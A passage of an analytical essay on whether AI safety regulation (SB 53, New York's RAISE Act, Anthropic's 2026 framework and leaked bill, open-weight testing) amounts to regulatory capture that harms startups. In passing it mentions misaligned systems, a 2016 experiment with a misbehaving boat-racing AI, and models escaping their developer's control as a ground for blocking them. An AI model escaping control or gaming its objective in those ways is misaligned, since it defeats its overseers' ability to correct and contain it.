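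Clark's policy proposals were mild by comparison. He wanted AI companies to listen to the public, including labor groups and religious leaders, and he wanted people to "force us" to share data about jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. He did not ask for licenses or limits on development. A hostile reader could find more to criticize elsewhere in the essay. Clark expected a crisis, and wrote that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". He also complained that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is just a machine, which is itself an accusation about motives.

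Sacks replied on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" built on fear, and called it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups. His two-sentence post gave no evidence for either claim. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, took Sacks to mean that talk of AI safety was merely a commercial tactic.

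Marc Andreessen and Elon Musk sided with Sacks. Musk's company xAI competes with Anthropic, and he had supported SB 1047 the year before. Sriram Krishnan, who had interviewed Casado about SB 1047 and was by then a White House adviser, accused AI safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Krishnan had a point about California's reach, because most of the leading American labs are based there and a law that binds them affects their customers everywhere.

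The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who hosts the *All-In* podcast with Sacks, made an argument closer to Casado's. He said that only rich companies could comply with 50 different sets of state rules. If each state's rules cost $2 million a year to follow and had nothing in common, the total would be $100 million, which a frontier lab could pay and a startup could not. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) later made the same case for a16z in *The Evidence Gap*. This is a good argument for a single federal law, which Anthropic also says it wants. It is a weaker argument against SB 53, because a startup that is exempt from most of a law in one state is no worse off when another state copies the law along with its exemption.

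### Was Anthropic behind the state laws?

Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation is poorly supported. According to Project Liberty, the National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states had adopted in 2025. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* found little evidence that Anthropic was behind the states' actions, though it noted that the company had spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times the previous quarter's amount. In *AI #138 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi, who was scathing about Sacks, could remember only one state bill that Anthropic had fully endorsed, SB 53.

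Three advocacy groups, not Anthropic, sponsored SB 53, and the state senate had already passed it 37–0 when Anthropic announced its support. Amodei later said that the company had proposed an early version of the revenue exemption, the part of the bill that protected startups. Anthropic was the only major lab to back the bill before its final passage. OpenAI said afterward that it could "live with" the law, and Meta called it a step in the right direction.

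Anthropic's opposition to a federal moratorium was better evidence for Sacks's accusation. In 2025 Congress considered blocking state AI laws for ten years, and Anthropic objected because the proposal offered no federal rules in their place. If it had passed, California could not have enforced SB 53. But the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and one company's lobbying can hardly explain that margin.

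Clark had also criticized New York's RAISE Act, the other prominent state bill of that year, which the legislature passed in June. It required large developers to write safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Clark wrote on X that some of its definitions were too broad and that it could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called "a real risk to smaller companies".

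Alex Bores, the assemblyman who wrote the bill, replied that Clark's criticism was misleading. He said the bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing power for final training runs, and that courts usually reserve maximum fines for severe violations. He accused Clark of repeating a falsehood that lobbyists were using against the bill. Some people who worried about AI safety were angrier and thought Anthropic was undermining a good law.

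Bores was right that the bill would have covered hardly any small companies, but it would have covered Casado's startup with a $104 million training run, and a $10 million fine could have ruined it. Clark's remark counts against Sacks, because a company that wanted to burden startups would have little reason to attack a bill for burdening them. The remark is also awkward for Anthropic, which would have had to obey the bill too. Concern for small companies is a convenient reason for a large one to give, as critics often say of a16z's own allies.

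New York eventually enacted a version much closer to California's. The Carnegie Endowment, the think tank that Cuéllar led when he worked on the California report, found that New York's law "harmonizes directly with existing rules" (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). So the first two states to regulate frontier models did not create the conflict that Palihapitiya feared, although laws on other AI topics still vary from state to state.

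### What Anthropic and its defenders replied

The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. On X he told Sacks that Anthropic had changed its views on regulation after it had learned from working with startups that simple rules could benefit everyone if they included a threshold to protect small companies. He compared transparency rules to food and medicine labels, and warned that without such rules a crisis might provoke the kind of restrictive regulation that had held back nuclear power. He described SB 53 as a light law that would produce evidence for federal rules.

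According to thezvi, Sacks had praised SB 53 a week earlier as a possible model for a national framework. If so, he and Clark disagreed less about the content of the rules than about whether a state should make them.

Amodei gave a longer answer on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that startups were among the company's most important customers and that it worked with tens of thousands of them. "Damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us," he added. He repeated that Anthropic preferred a federal standard and had supported SB 53 because Congress was slow.

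The argument about customers is sound for startups that use Claude, because Anthropic loses money when they fail. But Casado is also worried about startups that train their own models, and those startups are potential competitors. Anthropic could even gain if startups that now use free open-weight models had to pay for Claude. The exemption is the better defense because it protects small competitors as well as small customers. Amodei slightly overstated it when he wrote that SB 53 applied only to the very largest AI companies, since smaller developers of frontier models still have to publish basic information and report incidents.

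Other people defended Anthropic's sincerity. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, called the company "one of the good guys", but his firm had invested in it. An OpenAI employee known online as Roon wrote of Anthropic's staff that "it's obvious they are sincere", which was more persuasive because he worked for a competitor. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, thought nobody would publish an essay that sounded so strange to ordinary readers without believing it.

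This is a good answer to the charge that Clark was inventing dangers for profit. Companies seldom advertise a product by comparing it to a creature in a dark bedroom, and Clark had worried publicly about misbehaving AI since the boat experiment in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. Still, Clark's honesty doesn't show that Anthropic makes every lobbying decision in good faith.

A lab's sincerity in supporting a law doesn't change how the law affects competition. A startup covered by a bill would pay its lawyers the same amount whether a lab backed the bill from fear of catastrophe or to hold back its rivals. A sincere lab might even do more damage, because legislators are more likely to trust it. Roon's defense therefore answers Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of deliberate deception, but Anthropic has to point to the text of the law to answer Casado.

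### Sacks's concession

Sacks later moved closer to Casado's position. On the *All-In* podcast of March 27, 2026, he said Anthropic might have acted from ideology rather than a wish to shut out competitors, according to a paraphrase by MRC Free Speech America, a conservative advocacy group critical of Anthropic. The group quotes him as then saying, "Regardless, I do think it is a form of regulatory capture". He argued that Anthropic's policies would help big companies and create "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome".

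If the paraphrase is accurate, Sacks had dropped the most damaging part of his accusation, that the company was using fear as a pretext. He was still using the term "regulatory capture" in August, though under Wei's definition a rule does not count as capture just because it gives big companies an advantage.

He had also changed his target. In March he was objecting to what he called a "permissioning regime", in which companies would need federal approval to release new models or sell advanced chips abroad. Such a system could delay a startup for months, and a large company could survive the wait more easily. SB 53 requires no such approval, so a developer covered by the law can publish its documents and release its model the same day.

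## Would the labs' 2026 proposals hold back startups and open-weight models?

SB 53 mostly makes large developers publish documents. By June 2026 Anthropic thought that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient", and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that outside evaluators review the most powerful models and that the government have legal authority to block dangerous ones. This is much closer than SB 53 to the licensing that Casado warned the Senate about in 2023. In July the company took a position on open-weight models, and Amodei signed a letter about pacing the most advanced AI development. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress leaked in October.

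| Proposal | Who is covered | Main burden | Who writes the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| June framework | Models above 10²⁵ training operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Tests, risk reports, outside evaluation, security, possible blocking | Developers; outside evaluators review the results under standards from government and industry |
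| July position on open weights | All "sufficiently capable" models, open or closed | Safety tests before release | Not specified |
| Pacing | Developers of the very best models | Slower progress | Undecided |
| Leaked bill | Frontier labs | Evaluation, reports, possible court order against release | Registered evaluators, whom the labs may pay |

### What the rules would cost a challenger

The framework's computing threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, but its financial thresholds exempt most startups. The company in Casado's example, with a $104 million training run, would be exempt. A company with no revenue could still be covered because of its research spending, which does not count under SB 53. In an August 2026 interview summarized by the newsletter The AI Corner, Casado said that about 20 people had built one famous model for "probably $2 billion plus". A startup that spent that much in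 a year could face the full rules even if it had not yet sold anything.

Anthropic's summary of the framework does not estimate the cost of complying. If testing, evaluators and security cost $20 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would pay 4% of its revenue. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, so it would pay 0.03%. Relative to revenue, the smaller company's burden would be 130 times as heavy, which is the pattern Casado describes. But $20 million is only 1% of the cost of a $2 billion model, so it would rarely deter anyone from trying to compete at the frontier. Fines would also rise with a company's global revenue.

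Delay could hurt a challenger more than fees would. In August Sacks said an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans line up for driver's licenses, and predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Suppose a startup's new model would be the best available for three months before rivals matched it. A six-week wait would take up about half of that time, while a large lab could keep selling older models to its existing customers.

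Whether Sacks's remark fits depends on which version of the idea becomes law. According to The Decoder, Amodei wants AI models to pass inspections before release, as aircraft do under the Federal Aviation Administration. That could easily produce a queue. Under the leaked bill, a developer could release a model unless a judge stopped it.

Kahn answered Sacks by pointing out that San Francisco heavily regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. His example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weak evidence about frontier AI, where entering the market can cost billions of dollars, far more than opening a restaurant.

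### Amodei's answer to Gavin Baker

Sacks was joining an argument that the investor Gavin Baker had started on the *All-In* podcast. Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". In his own reply, Amodei answered the accusation of regulatory capture at length but did not address the alleged remark, as Sacks noticed.

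Amodei denied that the only options were to concentrate AI in a few hands through regulation or to distribute it widely without regulation. He thought his critics underrated fair institutions. Courts can seem stuffy and elitist, he wrote, but they protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does. He cited the exemptions in SB 53 and SB 1047. He said Anthropic had also recently advocated a testing process to the White House and CAISI, the federal office that evaluates AI models, and that this process would be stricter for models at the frontier than for those behind it.

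Amodei made a similar argument about pacing. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the speed of automated AI development. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed it. Amodei would slow only the very best models and leave alone the companies that are catching up. He wrote that this would hurt the frontier labs' business and help challengers, including open-weight developers.

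Amodei also argued that AI tends to concentrate power whatever the rules are, because the most capable models need enormous amounts of computing. He thought open weights help a little but shift power toward whoever owns the most chips. He wanted rules to constrain the frontier labs, address the dangers of AI and leave room for open models.

His argument about challengers is sound for a company that is still approaching the frontier. Once the company reaches it, it loses the advantage by design and faces the same tests as Anthropic, probably with fewer staff and less money. Equal treatment at that point is defensible, since a dangerous model is equally dangerous whoever builds it. But it means the rules would help a challenger least when it has become a serious competitor.

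Another problem with pacing is that challengers could catch up but not pull ahead. If Anthropic had to hold back its best model for six months, a rival six months behind could draw level, but the same limit would then apply to it. According to The AI Corner, Casado thinks that pricing power comes from being slightly better than the competition, and that customers seldom switch once they have bought credits from a supplier. Pacing could therefore leave incumbents with most of their customers, though without it some challengers might never draw level.

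### Who would write the tests?

Amodei's reply does not address a16z's main worry, that the labs could influence the tests themselves. McCune and his colleague Matt Perault made this argument earlier in the year in a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*. McCune imagined the ten biggest labs devising their own benchmarks, or standard tests, and a regulator approving them. The labs could then "shape the rules" so that no startup could compete, which he said "is how the regulatory capture game works."

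Perault said a16z regards requiring a benchmark score before a model can be released as a form of licensing. He trusted CAISI to devise a workable test now, but he expected a small group of companies to gain influence over the test if every release depended on it. He objected even to voluntary certification if certified companies got protection from lawsuits, because startups that struggled to qualify would be at a disadvantage.

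McCune was describing a type of proposal rather than Anthropic's framework, but the two overlap. Amodei supports a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body like FINRA, the self-regulatory organization that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. McCune's example of the danger was financial services. Anthropic also wants governments and industry to jointly set standards for evaluators. A lab that helped write a test could benefit from it without cheating, because it would already have the staff, data and paperwork the test required.

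Perault instead proposed offering many affordable benchmarks, so that customers could compare results and decide which models they trusted. This would make it harder for a few labs to control the tests, but it would also let a developer choose an easy one. Safety advocates soon complained that developers could do much the same with the evaluators in Anthropic's own bill.

### The leaked bill

Politico published the draft on October 16. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) recounts that the draft would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a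 federal judge, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. Labs could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

Anthropic's bill would be a poor way to keep startups out. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them, so the big labs would have no official standards to influence. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Such audits would be bad for safety, but they would be cheap for a small company.

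Critics thought a large company was using the draft to weaken the rules for itself, the kind of capture that most of Wei's experts feared. They compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July that would set standards for evaluators and make it easier to block a model. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was now the chief lawyer of Encode, an advocacy group, was "viscerally angry" about the draft. He pointed out that it would require a judge to consider the harm that blocking a model might do, but not the harm of leaving it available. Hashim did think the draft had better rules than the FRONTIER Act in some areas, such as security and AI systems that escape control.

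The preemption clause would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. In June, Anthropic had said Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. That framework called for standards for evaluators and the power to block models that posed a "significant risk" of catastrophe. The draft fell short on both points, although the framework had allowed for lighter requirements at first.

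Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics in a post quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that federal policymakers had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. He wrote that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and promised to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. On blocking, he wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency but also to guard against abuse. He thought it was probably time to reconsider the damage threshold, which came from California law.

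Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thought the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court later, because some AI disasters might be irreversible. To him, the draft looked like Anthropic putting its business interests first. Anthropic had a recent reason to fear sudden orders, since export controls had led it to switch off two of its most advanced models over the summer. Wanting protection from the government is self-interested, but competitors would get the same protection, so it is different from wanting to keep them out.

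*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei later accepted in a reply to Calvin that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. In that reply, he listed steps that had lost the company money or political goodwill, such as strict biological safeguards and support for SB 53. He also wrote that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry much more effectively if it is at the frontier. On that view, a proposal that helped Anthropic stay there would serve both its safety mission and its business, which makes its motives hard to read.

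Both companies also spend money on politics. Leading the Future, a super PAC that a16z helped launch in August 2025, began with more than $100 million in commitments, including some from other donors, such as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group said it raised $125 million that year from all its donors. On February 12, 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. These figures predate most of the 2026 midterm campaign.

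### Open-weight models

Anthropic took its July position in response to an industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By Willison's count, 235 companies signed it. The letter argued that reliance on a few closed models weakens competition, and that many outsiders can find and fix problems in open ones. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, and some people accused it of trying to protect its closed models from competition, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

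In Anthropic's reply, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated such a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He instead wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of another), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. The testing proposal could apply to some companies that the June framework exempts. For example, the framework exempts a developer with $100 million in revenue and $300 million in research spending, however capable its model is.

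As under SB 1047, closed labs might find the same duty easier to meet. An evaluator would have to judge an open model without its safeguards, because users can remove them. A closed model with the same abilities might pass because its developer can filter requests and monitor users. But if the open model could help someone start a pandemic, that would be a good reason to block it. Amodei wants to use tests to determine whether open models are riskier.

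Anthropic has made an argument much like Casado's about marginal risk. When the government restricted its models in June, the company objected that other models already offered the capability in question, The Next Web reported. Open-weight developers should be able to make the same argument.

The measures against China could affect startups sooner, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that, on December 3, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The lag may depend on the task. In October, the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity.

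Amodei says that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. If the crackdown and chip controls worked, these free models would presumably fall further behind. Startups that use them would have to accept worse models or pay for closed ones, including Anthropic's. Amodei's stated reason is that authoritarian governments could use powerful AI for military dominance and repression, a concern that reaches well beyond Anthropic. The law firm Mishcon de Reya was less sympathetic to complaints about distillation, noting that AI companies had themselves been sued over training on allegedly pirated books.

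Losing access to Chinese open-weight models would affect many American companies. In a November report, the Republican chairs of two House committees wrote that startups and large firms are adopting these models because they are cheap and easy to customize (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, one of Casado's investments. The chairs want to bar such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Amodei, by contrast, argued in July against banning American businesses from using them.

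### Casado's own forecasts

Casado expects a few firms to dominate the AI market in any case. 20VC listed "The Oligopoly Is Coming—Just Like Cloud" among the topics of its July 2025 interview with him, a comparison to cloud computing, which Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate. In August 2026 he guessed that the big labs would take about 80% of spending on AI models, while smaller and open-source models would handle about 60% of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. If both guesses are right, the big labs will earn about six times as much per token as everyone else.

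The AI Corner's account of the interview does not mention regulation. Casado explained the 80% by saying that large incumbents had historically done about that well. He also expected the big labs' advantage in buying computing power to fade once chip shortages eased, around 2028. So he and Amodei agree that the market would be concentrated even without safety rules, though Casado expects smaller and open models to do much of the work.

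This weakens the claim that safety rules would give a few labs control of the market. If those labs are going to take 80% of spending anyway, a testing law that raised their share to 83% would be responsible for only three percentage points. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much any of Anthropic's proposals would raise that share.

By Stigler's logic, the few large firms in an oligopoly can also capture a regulator more easily than hundreds of small firms could. McCune's worry about ten labs writing the benchmarks is therefore more plausible in the market Casado predicts than in a competitive one.

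If Casado's forecast is right, regulation could do the most harm by holding back smaller and open models. They would earn only about 20% of the money but handle most of the usage, often for customers who could not afford the big labs' prices. Most of Anthropic's testing proposals would not apply to these models while they are well behind the frontier. But Amodei supports testing open-weight models as they approach it, and Raschka estimates that the best of them is only three months behind.
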